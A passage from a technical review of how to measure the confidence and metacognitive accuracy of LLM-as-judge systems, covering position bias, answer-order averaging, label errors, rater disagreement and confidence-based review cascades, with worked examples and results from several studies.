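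Landesberg recommends stated probabilities over both token probabilities and 1–5 ratings, but gives no calibration figures for the ratings. Landesberg's explanation is that token probabilities measure confidence after the model has committed to answering "A" or "B", while asking for a probability makes it consider its uncertainty. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The comparison is also better evidence about calibration than about how well confidence ranks errors. Token probabilities do rank errors to some extent, since the implied verdict was right 69% and 61% of the time in the two extreme groups, against 43% and 36% in the groups next to them. With stated probabilities, verdicts in the extreme groups were right 88% and 76% of the time. But the two methods may imply different verdicts on the same pair, so stated probabilities could have produced better verdicts as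 well as better confidence. A fair comparison of AUC2 or M-ratio would attach both kinds of confidence to the same verdicts.

Agreement across samples is a coarse measure of confidence, because five runs can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which gives at most three levels. If a judge has a 98% chance of choosing its preferred verdict on each run, all five runs will agree about 90% of the time. Agreement is likely to be more informative for judges that reason before answering, because their reasoning can differ between runs.

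Variation between runs may not indicate errors. In another experiment, Landesberg had a judge score four answers to each of 500 prompts, repeating the scoring five times. Across five groups of prompts, sorted by how much the scores varied, the correlation between variation and wrong choices was −0.22, so the judge made slightly fewer mistakes where its scores varied more. When the judge instead stated a 95% interval for each score, wider intervals went with more mistakes (a correlation of 0.33), although only 74% of the intervals contained the true value. With only five groups, both correlations are weak evidence, and they come from scores for single answers, not comparisons.

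One can also imitate a reward model by having an LLM score each answer separately and taking the difference. This can miss many differences that the judge would detect by comparing the answers directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale of 0 to 100, and its scores tied on 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When Landesberg showed it both answers together and allowed ties, it called a tie on only 3.9%. On pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, GPT-5 picked that answer 78.5% of the time in direct comparison.

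### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Stated confidence is also coarse, because models mostly reuse a few values. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100 on knowledge, maths and misconception questions. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were correct.

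How often a judge gives its higher confidence value affects AUC2 and meta-d' differently. Take an ideal judge with 80% accuracy that uses only two confidence values. If it gives the higher value to 70% of its right verdicts, its AUC2 is 0.69. If it gives the higher value to 95% of them, its AUC2 falls to 0.56, because most comparisons between a right and a wrong verdict are ties. Its true meta-d' is 1.68 in both cases, because the ideal judge in the fit has the same ties. But in the 95% case the estimate of meta-d' depends on the few verdicts at the lower value, about 40 right and 36 wrong in 1,000, so the 95% interval for the M-ratio widens from about ±0.2 to about ±0.35.

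Rare values cause a second problem. If a judge gives 60, 65 or 70 only a handful of times each, treating every number as its own level leaves many cells empty, and the padding starts to affect the results. Splitting the scale into equal ranges doesn't help, because nearly everything lands in the top range. It is better to check which values the judge uses and merge the rare ones with their neighbours.

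Dai and Wang found that a scale of 0 to 20 worked better than 0 to 100, raising the M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.08 for all six models and a seventh added for this test. A scale of 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d' for every model. Raising the bottom of the 0–100 scale to 60 made results worse because the models kept giving numbers near the top. GPT-5.2's M-ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69.

However, they calculate meta-d' by counting a report as high confidence if it is above 90% of the scale (or 95%, in a second version), then subtracting the z-score of the type-2 false-alarm rate from that of the hit rate. This is not the meta-d' that Maniscalco and Lau fit. The result depends on where the threshold falls, which changes with the scale. Above 90% means 91 or more on the 0–100 scale, 19 or 20 on the 0–20 scale, and 5 on the 0–5 scale. The two Llama 4 models' most common report was 90, which is just below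 the 90% version's threshold on the 0–100 scale.

Some of the apparent gain may therefore come from the threshold. However, ECE, which doesn't use this threshold, was also lowest on the 0–20 scale for all six models. M-ratios also have other problems on open-ended questions, and the questions weren't pairwise comparisons. The 0–20 scale is still a reasonable first choice for a pairwise judge, but it is worth checking in a pilot.

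### What answer order does to the measures

Showing each pair in both orders gives two verdicts and two confidence reports. A researcher can keep the verdicts separate or combine them into one.

If they stay separate, recording which slot the judge picked is important. The leaning judge from the first section has a d' of 1.81, but someone who recorded only that it was right 80% of the time, and assumed no lean, would estimate it at 1.68. The error is much larger with a stronger lean. A judge with the same d' but a c of −1.2 would be right 68% of the time, and the same assumption would give a d' of 0.95.

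*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in the models researchers use to combine verdicts from many judges. These models give each judge a "sensitivity", which is how strongly its log-odds respond to a difference in quality. This is the slope of a logistic curve, not d', but it has a similar purpose. If γ is the sensitivity, x the difference in quality and β the judge's preference for the first slot, the better answer wins with log-odds γx + β when it comes first and γx − β when it comes second.

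Averaging the two probabilities cancels the direction of the lean but flattens the curve. Let D be the share of first-slot choices minus the share of second-slot choices when the answers are equally good. Near equal quality, the slope of the averaged curve is:

apparent sensitivity = γ × (1 − D²)

A judge that picks the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time has D = 0.8, so its sensitivity appears to be only 36% of its true value. This preference for the first answer pushes both probabilities towards the flat ends of the logistic curve, where a difference in quality changes them less.

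Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 18 judges, and for 15 of them could compare sensitivity with and without a term for position. Including position raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 of the 15, and the size of the change closely matched the prediction. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67. But only six of the 15 intervals for the change excluded zero, so for the other nine judges the change could be due to chance. Correcting for position bias also doesn't always reveal sensitivity. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first slot more than 99% of the time when shown pairs in both orders, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the correction.

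Swapping the answer order and averaging, which many researchers treat as a cure for position bias, did not fully restore sensitivity. Across the 15 judges, the median sensitivity after averaging was 93% of the value from the model with a position term, and Llama-4-Scout's was 54%.

The same flattening affects confidence. Suppose the evidence favours an answer with log-odds of 1, which is a probability of 73%, and the judge's lean adds 2.2 for the first slot. The judge then gives that answer 96% when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. The average of these is 60%, which understates the evidence. Averaging the log-odds, 3.2 and −1.2, gives 1 and recovers the 73%. (Stated probabilities of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace them with something like 1% and 99% first.)

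If the lean is the same on every pair, averaging probabilities still ranks one judge's verdicts correctly and AUC2 doesn't change, but the lean would distort calibration and comparisons between judges. If the lean varies from pair to pair, the ranking also becomes less accurate.

Combining the orders also removes noise. If the noise in the two orders has a correlation of ρ, averaging the evidence multiplies d' by √(2/(1 + ρ)). For the leaning judge:

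| Correlation of noise between orders | d' after averaging | Accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2.09 | 85% |
| 0 | 2.55 | 90% |

The combined judge is therefore different from, and usually better than, the one that sees each pair once. A study should measure whichever version people will use, and shouldn't compare one judge's single-order d' or M-ratio with another judge's combined value.

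### Ties, reversals and identical answers

A judge calls a tie when the evidence falls near the cut on the evidence line. Suppose an unbiased judge with a d' of 1.68 calls a tie whenever the evidence is within 0.3 of the midpoint, which happens on 17% of pairs. Dropping those pairs raises its accuracy from 80% to 85% and its apparent d' to 2.05. Counting each tie as half right, as Liu and colleagues do, gives an accuracy of 79% and a d' of 1.61, which are much closer to the original values. But a meta-d' fit can't use half-right verdicts. When measuring confidence, the best way to handle ties is to ask the judge which answer it would choose if it had to, and record that choice at the lowest confidence level.

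The leaning judge reverses on 200 of its 1,000 pairs, meaning it picks a different answer after the swap. It is right on 700 of the other 800, so dropping the reversals would raise its accuracy to 87.5% but discard some information. If the judge prefers the first slot both times but more strongly in one order, the answer that came first in that order is more likely to be better. Averaging the evidence from the two orders gets 117 of the 200 reversed pairs right, assuming no noise between orders.

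Pairs without a better answer help to show where a judge's preferences come from. Usami and colleagues counted what happened on 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements:

| Judge | Same answer both times | Same slot both times | Tie in one order only | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

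Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B both expressed a preference almost every time, but position explains nearly all of Llama's preferences and only about half of Qwen's. Qwen may have applied a consistent criterion in the other half, and some of those preferences may be correct, because answers that meet the same requirements can differ in other ways.

Identical answers avoid this ambiguity, and Usami and colleagues call any preference between them "dark current". They also show that it can depend on the kind of input. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 identical pairs of ordinary text but chose a winner on all 80 pairs of empty or blank answers. Pooling the two groups would give a dark current rate of 67% and hide the difference between them.

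A judge can pass this test and still be poor at picking the better answer. In a later experiment, two Qwen judges each compared 102 identical pairs under neutral instructions and 102 under strict ones, and neither expressed a preference. On 102 matched pairs with a labelled better answer, Qwen2.5-32B picked that answer 82% of the time under neutral instructions but only 59% under strict ones, with ties counted as misses. The other judge fell from 87% to 79%. Identical pairs can't reveal this drop, because a judge that always calls a tie gets a perfect score on them.

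They can't rule out position bias either, as Llama-3.1-8B's results on identical and reworded pairs show. A data set therefore needs identical pairs, reworded pairs of equal quality, and pairs with a known better answer. Only the pairs with a known better answer can be used to calculate d', AUC2 or meta-d', because the others have no right verdict.

### A procedure for collecting verdicts and confidence

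The following procedure would produce data that suit all the measures discussed so far:

1. Run a pilot of about 100 pairs, with the judge's prompt and settings fixed. Ask for a verdict first and then a confidence from 0 to 20, in the same reply. If one value covers most of the reports, try another scale or wording before collecting the main data.
2. Show every pair in both orders, in separate conversations, and randomise the sequence of requests so that changes in the service over time don't affect one order more than the other.
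3. Require a choice. If the judge must be free to call a tie in normal use, record the tie, then ask for a forced choice and give it the lowest confidence.
4. Record the slot that held the better answer, the slot the judge picked, the stated confidence and, where available, the token probabilities of both labels. The researcher can then compare two kinds of confidence on the same verdicts.
5. Mix in at least 50 identical pairs and 50 reworded pairs of equal quality. Have people check that the reworded pairs really are equal, and report the two kinds separately.
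6. Use the pilot to merge the confidence values into three to five levels, each with a reasonable number of verdicts. Fix the rule for doing this before looking at which verdicts in the main data are right.
7. Calculate d', c, AUC2 and meta-d' from the separate verdicts, resampling whole pairs to get the intervals. If people will use the judge in both orders, average the log-odds for each pair and repeat the analysis on the combined verdicts.
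8. For a reward model, save both scores and check whether the margins have similar spreads in each subject. For an ensemble, save every member's scores, so that the plain margin can serve as the baseline.

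## How wrong and disputed labels distort the measurement

Besides the judge's picks and confidence, every type-2 measure requires labels to identify which verdicts were wrong, and some of those labels are mistaken. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models know their own abilities, reports an audit in which one researcher checked 420 automatically scored items without seeing the scores and disagreed with 42 of the scores. Most of these disagreements came from failures to parse a model's output, not from bad labels, but a parsing failure can also make a right answer look wrong.

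### Random label errors

Suppose first that label errors have nothing to do with confidence. Let a be the share of verdicts marked right that truly are right, and b the share of verdicts marked wrong that truly are wrong. Draw one verdict marked right and one marked wrong. There are three possibilities:

- Both marks are correct, with probability ab. The verdict marked right then has more confidence with a probability equal to the true AUC2.
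- Both marks are incorrect, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The probability is then 1 minus the true AUC2.
- Only one mark is correct, so the two verdicts are both right or both wrong. The probability is then 0.5.

Adding these up gives:

observed AUC2 = 0.5 + (true AUC2 − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) also models mislabelled training data as two groups that each mix the true classes, and *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) uses a linear relation of the same form.

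Suppose an ideal judge gets 900 of 1,000 pairs right and has a true AUC2 of 0.861. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 45 right verdicts are marked wrong and 5 wrong verdicts are marked right. Of the 860 verdicts marked right, 855 are right, so a = 0.994. Of the 140 marked wrong, only 95 are wrong, so b = 0.679. The observed AUC2 is therefore 0.5 + (0.861 − 0.5) × (a + b − 1) = 0.743.

The judge appears to be 86% accurate, and an ideal judge of that accuracy would have an AUC2 of 0.819. The judge being measured therefore looks inefficient, even though its confidence is as good as its evidence allows. M-ratio also understates the judge's efficiency. If this judge had two confidence levels and gave the higher one to 70% of its right verdicts, its M-ratio would appear to be about 0.77 instead of 1.

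The table repeats the calculation for ideal judges of different accuracy, always with 5% label error.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | b | True AUC2 | Measured AUC2 | AUC2 expected at measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.0% | 0.89 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.651 |
| 80% | 77.0% | 0.83 | 0.759 | 0.711 | 0.731 |
| 90% | 86.0% | 0.68 | 0.861 | 0.743 | 0.819 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 0.50 | 0.921 | 0.709 | 0.867 |
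| 98% | 93.2% | 0.28 | 0.963 | 0.629 | 0.898 |

Label errors distort the measurement more as judges improve, because the number of correct verdicts marked wrong hardly changes while the number of real errors falls. At every accuracy in the table, between 35 and 49 of 1,000 verdicts are correct but marked wrong. A judge that is 70% accurate makes 300 real errors, but one that is 98% accurate makes only 20, which is fewer than the false ones. Label errors that were harmless when a benchmark was new can therefore make it useless for measuring confidence once the best judges get most of it right.

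Faulty labels also cause some correct, high-confidence verdicts to be counted as errors. With the two confidence levels just described, the 90% judge makes about 13 high-confidence errors in 1,000 verdicts, but scoring it against the faulty labels gives 44.

Random label errors matter less when a researcher compares two confidence signals on the same verdicts, such as stated probabilities and token probabilities. Both signals share the same a and b, so the gap between their AUC2 values shrinks but their order stays the same. The measured order can be wrong when the comparison is between judges, because their a and b can differ. In the table, the 98% judge has a lower measured AUC2 than the 80% judge.

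If an audit provides estimates of a and b, inverting the formula also recovers the true value from the measured one. For the 90% judge, dividing the measured 0.243 above chance by 0.673 gives the true 0.361. The division increases the sampling error by about half, and the correction works only if the label errors are random.

### Errors that follow difficulty, length or style

They often aren't. In the running example, it makes a large difference which 50 of the 1,000 labels are wrong:

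| Where the 50 label errors fall | Measured accuracy | Measured AUC2 |
|---|---|---|
| No label errors | 80.0% | 0.650 |
| Anywhere, at random | 77.0% | 0.622 |
| Only on low-confidence verdicts | 78.3% | 0.673 |
| Only on high-confidence verdicts | 76.3% | 0.595 |

When label errors fall on low-confidence verdicts, AUC2 goes up. Most of the affected verdicts are correct, but the wrong labels count them as mistakes, so the judge's low confidence in them looks justified.

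Wrong labels are likely to distort the measurement on hard pairs, because people mislabel these pairs more often and judges are less sure of them. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) analysed label errors that are more common on some cases than others. They proved that, under a broad set of conditions, ordering cases by their true probability is still the best possible ordering when measured against the faulty labels. This is reassuring for anyone who trains a confidence signal on such labels, but the measured AUC2 can still be inaccurate, and the worse of two imperfect signals can still score higher.

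Errors that follow length or style can favour one signal over another. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, scored the same answers to factual questions with seven automatic methods and used each set of scores to rank eight measures of uncertainty. The ranking depended on the scoring method. Methods based on word overlap or text similarity tended to penalise long answers, and some uncertainty measures also treat long answers as doubtful. The length of the answer alone, used as an uncertainty measure, was competitive under those scoring methods and came last when a language model did the scoring. (Santilli and colleagues describe AUC2 as unbiased under random errors. They mean that no measure gains an unfair advantage, since the value itself still moves towards 0.5.)

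The same could happen with pairwise judges. Suppose some labels mark a longer answer as better when it is worse. A judge with the same bias will confidently pick the longer answer and be marked right, while a judge without it will confidently pick the better answer and have that counted as a confident error. Labels from another language model carry a similar risk. Santilli and colleagues recommend language models as scorers because they agreed best with people on 450 checked answers, but warn that using the same model for both the scoring and the confidence could inflate the results.

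Cacioli's *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* shows how much a biased scorer can change the results. The scorer accepted an answer only if it matched a known correct answer or was spelled very similarly, so it often rejected correct answers given inside a longer sentence. Compared with 1,200 human judgements, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli then also accepted answers that contained a known correct answer, which raised agreement with people from 0.76 to 0.86. The table gives the TriviaQA results before and after this change, where meta-I2r is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes.

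| Model | Accuracy | Meta-I2r | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 42.7% → 56.0% | 0.328 → 0.206 | 0.855 → 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 42.8% → 47.8% | 0.292 → 0.300 | 0.839 → 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 54.3% → 58.4% | 0.276 → 0.263 | 0.831 → 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 60.0% → 62.7% | 0.143 → 0.151 | 0.747 → 0.760 |

Mistral fell from first place to third on both measures of confidence. The original headline result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, also weakened. The rank correlation between accuracy and meta-I2r went from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and was zero on the other question set.

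Random labeling errors can't explain the change in Mistral's AUC2. About 23% of the answers that the old scorer marked wrong were right, and random errors on that scale would have lowered Mistral's AUC2 from 0.79 to about 0.72. The actual errors raised it to 0.86. Mistral's confidence must therefore have been lower on the correct answers that the scorer missed than on the ones it accepted, so counting the missed answers as wrong raised its AUC2. The corrected labels also contain errors. In a further check covering seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the corrected scorer rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

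### Blinded adjudication in the JEV study

Li and colleagues had people recheck labels on 990 of their items. A team member who couldn't see the labels or the judges' outputs examined all 163 items where JEV or GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the label, plus 20 where both had agreed with it. A language model made a second pass, and one of the researchers settled the 39 cases where the two passes differed.

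The biggest surprise was HaluEval, the evidence-checking task. JEV and GPT-6 had both "missed" the same 26 of the 240 answers, and the evidence didn't support the label for 24 of them. In 23 of those cases, the label called an answer made up when the evidence supported it. Replacing the faulty labels changed which judge looked better:

| | JEV, original labels | JEV, corrected | GPT-6, original labels | GPT-6, corrected |
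|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 240 answers | 30 | 10 | 32 | 4 |
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

(The Brier scores are again half the published values.) GPT-6 was mostly confident and right, though it looked like the more overconfident judge on the original labels.

These label errors weren't random with respect to confidence either. Only 4 of the 32 answers counted as GPT-6's errors were real errors. If label errors at that rate were random, confidence that perfectly separated correct verdicts from mistaken ones would give an AUC2 of only about 0.56. The equivalent limit for JEV is about 0.59. Yet both judges had an AUC2 of about 0.83 on the full set of 3,000 answers. Unless the 240 checked answers are very unusual, the judges must have been less confident on the mislabelled ones. Much of that 0.83 seems to reflect lower confidence on items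 with doubtful labels rather than on mistaken verdicts.

JudgeBench is supposed to have one correct answer per pair, and its labels held up well for JEV, with the recheck confirming 60 of 75 errors. For GPT-6, the recheck confirmed only 5 of 24 errors, overturned 2, and couldn't decide the other 17, often because both answers seemed acceptable. If GPT-6 had been as confident on the 19 unconfirmed errors as on its right verdicts, its AUC2 couldn't have been above about 0.60, but it was 0.907. So GPT-6 was usually less confident on pairs that the human checkers couldn't settle than on those it got right. That is useful in a judge, but it isn't the same as recognising its own mistakes. The close match between GPT-6's AUC2 and the expected value calculated earlier is therefore weaker evidence about its efficiency than it seemed.

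This recheck was limited because members of the research team did it themselves and looked almost entirely at verdicts marked wrong. Correcting only those labels can miss cases where a judge agrees with a faulty label. To estimate both a and b, an audit also needs a random sample of verdicts marked right, and 20 is too few. Reviewers should not see the judge's confidence, since knowing that a judge was 99% sure could sway them.

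### When people disagree

Some disagreements come from differing preferences rather than mistakes. The first checker and the language model agreed on only 58% of the RewardBench items in the recheck, which include many questions of taste, compared with 93% on HaluEval. A judge's low confidence on a question of taste may correctly reflect that people differ.

For example, suppose people split 90–10 on 500 pairs and 60–40 on another 500. A judge always picks the more popular answer and states that answer's exact vote share, 90% or 60%, as its confidence, so no judge could predict people's choices better. The table shows how it scores against three kinds of label, the last two taken from five raters per pair.

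| Label | Pairs used | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater's choice | 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Majority of five | 1,000 | 84% | 75% | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 339 | 98% | 86% | 0.12 | 0.94 |

The judge is perfectly calibrated against individual raters but underconfident against majorities. Its AUC2 ranges from 0.70 to 0.94 depending on how the raters' labels are combined, although its verdicts and confidence never change. AUC2 values from benchmarks that combine raters differently therefore aren't comparable, even if every rater was careful.

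Real majority labels can also make a judge look better than people. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (short descriptions of changes to a program). These are ratings of single items, not pairwise verdicts, and the study doesn't measure confidence. The table gives results for 400 commit messages, which six people rated on how well each message explained the reason for a change. The figures are Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

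| | All 400 | Unanimous (85) | One point apart (115) | Further apart (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with each other | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4 with the median rating | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| One rater with the median of the others | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.57 |

GPT-4's apparent lead over people overall, and its wide lead on the most disputed messages, come partly from an uneven comparison. The top row compares individuals with other individuals, while GPT-4 is compared with a median, which smooths out individual quirks. When a person is also compared with a median, GPT-4's lead on the disputed messages shrinks to 0.06, which isn't statistically significant.

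Choosing items by how much people disagreed also favours the judge. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo still led in the fairer comparison. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two raters to decide which summaries counted as disputed, the human led by about as much. A researcher who sorted pairs by rater disagreement and compared a judge's confidence across the groups would need a similar control.

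Keeping only unanimous items removes much of the dispute, but it can discard most of the items. All six raters agreed on only 8.5% of the commit messages when they rated how well each one described the change itself. Raters can also agree by chance. On messages where five raters gave the same rating for how well the message explained the reason for the change, the sixth rater's α with them was 0.76, not 1. Unanimous subsets also remove the pairs on which a judge ought to be unsure, which is a drawback when measuring confidence.

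The alternative is to keep the human votes and ask the judge to predict them. *BayesJudge* combines human and AI verdicts into probabilities for "A", "tie" and "B" instead of a single label, and its uncertainty correlated significantly with human disagreement on a set of machine-written summaries. It also proves that raters must be allowed to declare a tie. Forced choices can't distinguish a group where 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B from one where 30% prefer A, 20% prefer B and half see no difference, because 60% could choose A in both. Forcing the judge to choose is still useful for calculating d', but the human labels should record ties.

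### Whether "wrong" means anything on matters of preference

He et al. argue that for subjective qualities, such as whether a summary is concise, a single correct rating may not exist. They call treating a median rating as the truth the "ground-truth illusion". If several ratings are defensible, a judge that gives one of them hasn't made a mistake that low confidence could signal. On this view, d' and M-ratio don't apply to disputed pairs, because both measures require that one answer really is better.

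Much disagreement may also be ordinary error, since raters get tired, misread instructions and differ in expertise. *BayesJudge* estimates how each rater tends to go wrong, and it found different patterns for experts and crowdworkers without using information about which raters were which. A vote share counts careless and careful votes equally. If 40% of raters miss a factual error, a judge that reports 60% confidence in the accurate answer is predicting how many raters will notice the error. Rater disagreement also doesn't account for most of what AI judges get wrong. On summaries whose raters all gave the same score for content, three newer models and two multi-agent systems reached an α of only 0.52 to 0.68 with that score.

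One way to tell whether a disputed pair has a right answer is to see whether more checking settles it. The JudgeBench checkers could use reference works and run code, and they reached a decision on 58 of the 69 pairs where JEV and GPT-6 disagreed, siding with GPT-6 on 57. A verdict on those 58 pairs can clearly be wrong, even if a quick vote would have been split. If informed people go on disagreeing about which of two poems is better, "wrong" can only mean that the judge failed to predict the choice of some specified group. That failure can still be measured, but low confidence is then a forecast of other people's choices rather than a sign that the judge knows it has made a mistake.

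A study of preferences can therefore score the judge's probabilities directly against the vote shares. If it also reports AUC2 against individual votes, it should state the highest AUC2 that the vote shares allow. In the invented example that maximum is 0.70, so a judge that scored 0.70 could not score higher. The same score from an 80% accurate judge on maths questions would suggest that its confidence could better separate its right verdicts from its wrong ones.

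## What knowing its own errors lets a judge contribute to oversight

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes scalable oversight as assessing AI on tasks where expertise, cost or time limits human evaluation. AI judges can do some of the checking, but someone still has to decide which of their verdicts to trust. A person with time to check 360 of 1,000 verdicts will catch many more errors if the judge can identify the doubtful ones.

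On one view, we should therefore measure a judge by how many more final decisions the pipeline gets right when it uses the judge's confidence, and by how much checking that takes. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that a cheap judge needn't be right everywhere if it can identify where it is likely to be wrong.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade's accuracy depends on three numbers:

cascade accuracy = coverage × accuracy of accepted verdicts + (1 − coverage) × reviewer's accuracy on the rest

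In the running example, the cascade accepts the judge's 640 confident verdicts, of which 560 are right, and sends the other 360 pairs to a reviewer. A reviewer who is right on 85% of those gets 306 right, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 86.6%. A reviewer who is right on 70% gets 252 right, which raises it only to 81.2%. The judge itself was right on 66.7% of these pairs, so a reviewer below that level would lower overall accuracy. No reviewer can raise accuracy above 92%, because the cascade accepts the 80 confident errors without review.

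The reviewer's accuracy here means accuracy on the pairs the judge refers to the reviewer, which are usually hard for everyone. GPT-6 Astra was right on 90.0% of 4,850 benchmark items, but on only 75.0% of the 1,106 items where JEV's confidence was below 0.9.

If the judge sent 360 randomly chosen pairs to the reviewer, and the reviewer's accuracy was 85% whichever pairs were sent, their combined accuracy would be 81.8%. So 4.8 of the 6.6 points gained come from using the judge's confidence to choose which pairs to review. In general, this part of the gain equals the coverage times the difference between the judge's accuracy on accepted verdicts and its overall accuracy.

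The three judges compared earlier, which all have an AUC2 of 0.65 and an accuracy of 80%, give very different cascades with the 85% reviewer:

| | Running example | Cautious judge | Judge that flags rarely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs passed on | 360 | 760 | 60 |
| Cascade accuracy | 86.6% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Extra right decisions per 100 reviews | 18 | 11 | 85 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 92% | 100% | 86% |

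A team would do best with the judge that flags rarely if it has time for only 60 reviews, and with the cautious judge if it has time for 760.

### JEV as a first judge

Li and colleagues built a cascade with JEV as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and its verdict stood if the probability it gave the winning answer averaged at least 0.9. Otherwise GPT-6 Astra judged the pair without seeing JEV's output. The researchers chose the threshold on 96 pairs, using a rule they had fixed in advance, and tested the cascade on 1,610 others.

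| | RewardBench (1,340) | JudgeBench (270) | All (1,610) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | 92.8% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| GPT-6 alone | 92.4% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Cascade | 93.7% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| Pairs passed on | 25% | 65% | 31% |
| Share of JEV's errors among them | 82% | 90% | 85% |
| Fee, compared with GPT-6 alone | 27% | 67% | 41% |

Overall, the cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 and cost 41% as much. The gain came entirely from RewardBench, where JEV was already as accurate as GPT-6. On JudgeBench, the cascade was 0.7 points less accurate, which could be due to chance.

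A cascade can be more accurate than its second judge only on the pairs where it accepts the first judge's verdict, because the second judge decides the rest. JEV must therefore have been about 1.7 points more accurate than GPT-6 on the RewardBench pairs it kept. Faulty labels may explain some of this advantage. In the earlier human recheck, JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 29 of the 400 RewardBench pairs, and the checkers sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on 5.

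Li and colleagues' live test was harder, using two new sets on which JEV is weak: 400 pairs from PPE and 170 JudgeBench pairs whose answers came from a different model. They set a threshold for each set using 100 other labelled pairs, and got 0.95 and 0.99. JEV alone was right on 76.1% of the test pairs. The cascade and GPT-6 were each right on 90.2%, but the cascade sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and so cost only a quarter less than using GPT-6 alone. At the original threshold of 0.9, it would have sent 60% and been half a point less accurate.

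These results show that using JEV's confidence can save money without losing accuracy, but the gain from the confidence itself is modest. The cascade was right on 90.2% of the 4,850 benchmark items, compared with the 89.0% expected from passing randomly chosen items on for the same total fee.

### Errors that judges share

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, reached a less favourable conclusion about cascades. They had JEV and three fast, lower-priced LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek grade single pieces of text against written criteria, such as how well an essay handles grammar. They then took JEV's 12 most confident errors from each of seven data sets and checked the LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) gave the same wrong answer as JEV.

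Independent errors would have produced about 50.3%. Rao and Callison-Burch estimated this figure from how often each LLM judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct label, so a general tendency to mark harshly can't explain the gap. The Decider, a model from Perplexity that works like JEV, showed the same pattern, with 86.5% against the 47.9% expected from independent errors.

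As a result, cascades had little to gain. With the three LLM judges as the second stage, no JEV cascade beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers picked each threshold using the test data. When they picked thresholds on separate data in the main experiment, the cascades did worse than the best single judge on six of nine data sets. But on seven of the nine, a cascade matched the best LLM judge for less than half its cost.

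The two studies conflict less than they seem to, partly because they use different baselines. Li and colleagues compared their cascade with its own second judge, while Rao and Callison-Burch compared theirs with the best judge available. Against the best judge, the gains in the JEV study nearly vanish. GPT-5.6 Sol alone was right on 91.1% of the 4,850 items, compared with 90.2% for the cascade with GPT-6 and 91.2% for a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6.

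Among the second judges, GPT-6 was much better than JEV on JudgeBench and corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors there, because it could work out answers that JEV could not. The cheaper LLM judges were mostly about as good as JEV at grading against criteria. They differed significantly from JEV in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and JEV was ahead in four of those.

On the most confident errors, however, the studies agree closely. JEV had a confidence of exactly 1 on 2,332 benchmark items and was right on 97.8% of them, leaving about 51 errors. GPT-6 was right or wrong together with JEV on all but two of these items, so it made at least 49 of the same errors, or about 96%.

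Some of these shared "errors" are not real, because two judges that reject the same faulty label will appear to share a mistake. Many of the items in the JEV study came from HaluEval, whose labels were often wrong when both judges disagreed with them. In the other study, 72 of JEV's confident errors came from data sets with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed on 62 of those.

### Why M-ratio cannot reveal shared errors

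The value of a cascade depends on which pairs the second judge gets wrong. M-ratio is calculated from a single judge's verdicts and confidence, so it doesn't measure this.

Suppose the judge in the running example passes its 360 doubtful pairs to a second judge that is right on 850 of the 1,000 pairs. The second judge's 150 errors could fall in different places:

| Where the second judge errs | Right on the 360 pairs | Cascade accuracy |
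|---|---|---|
| On 15% of every group of pairs | 306 | 86.6% |
| On 60% of the first judge's errors and 3.75% of its right verdicts | 279 | 83.9% |
| Only on pairs the first judge accepts | 360 | 92.0% |

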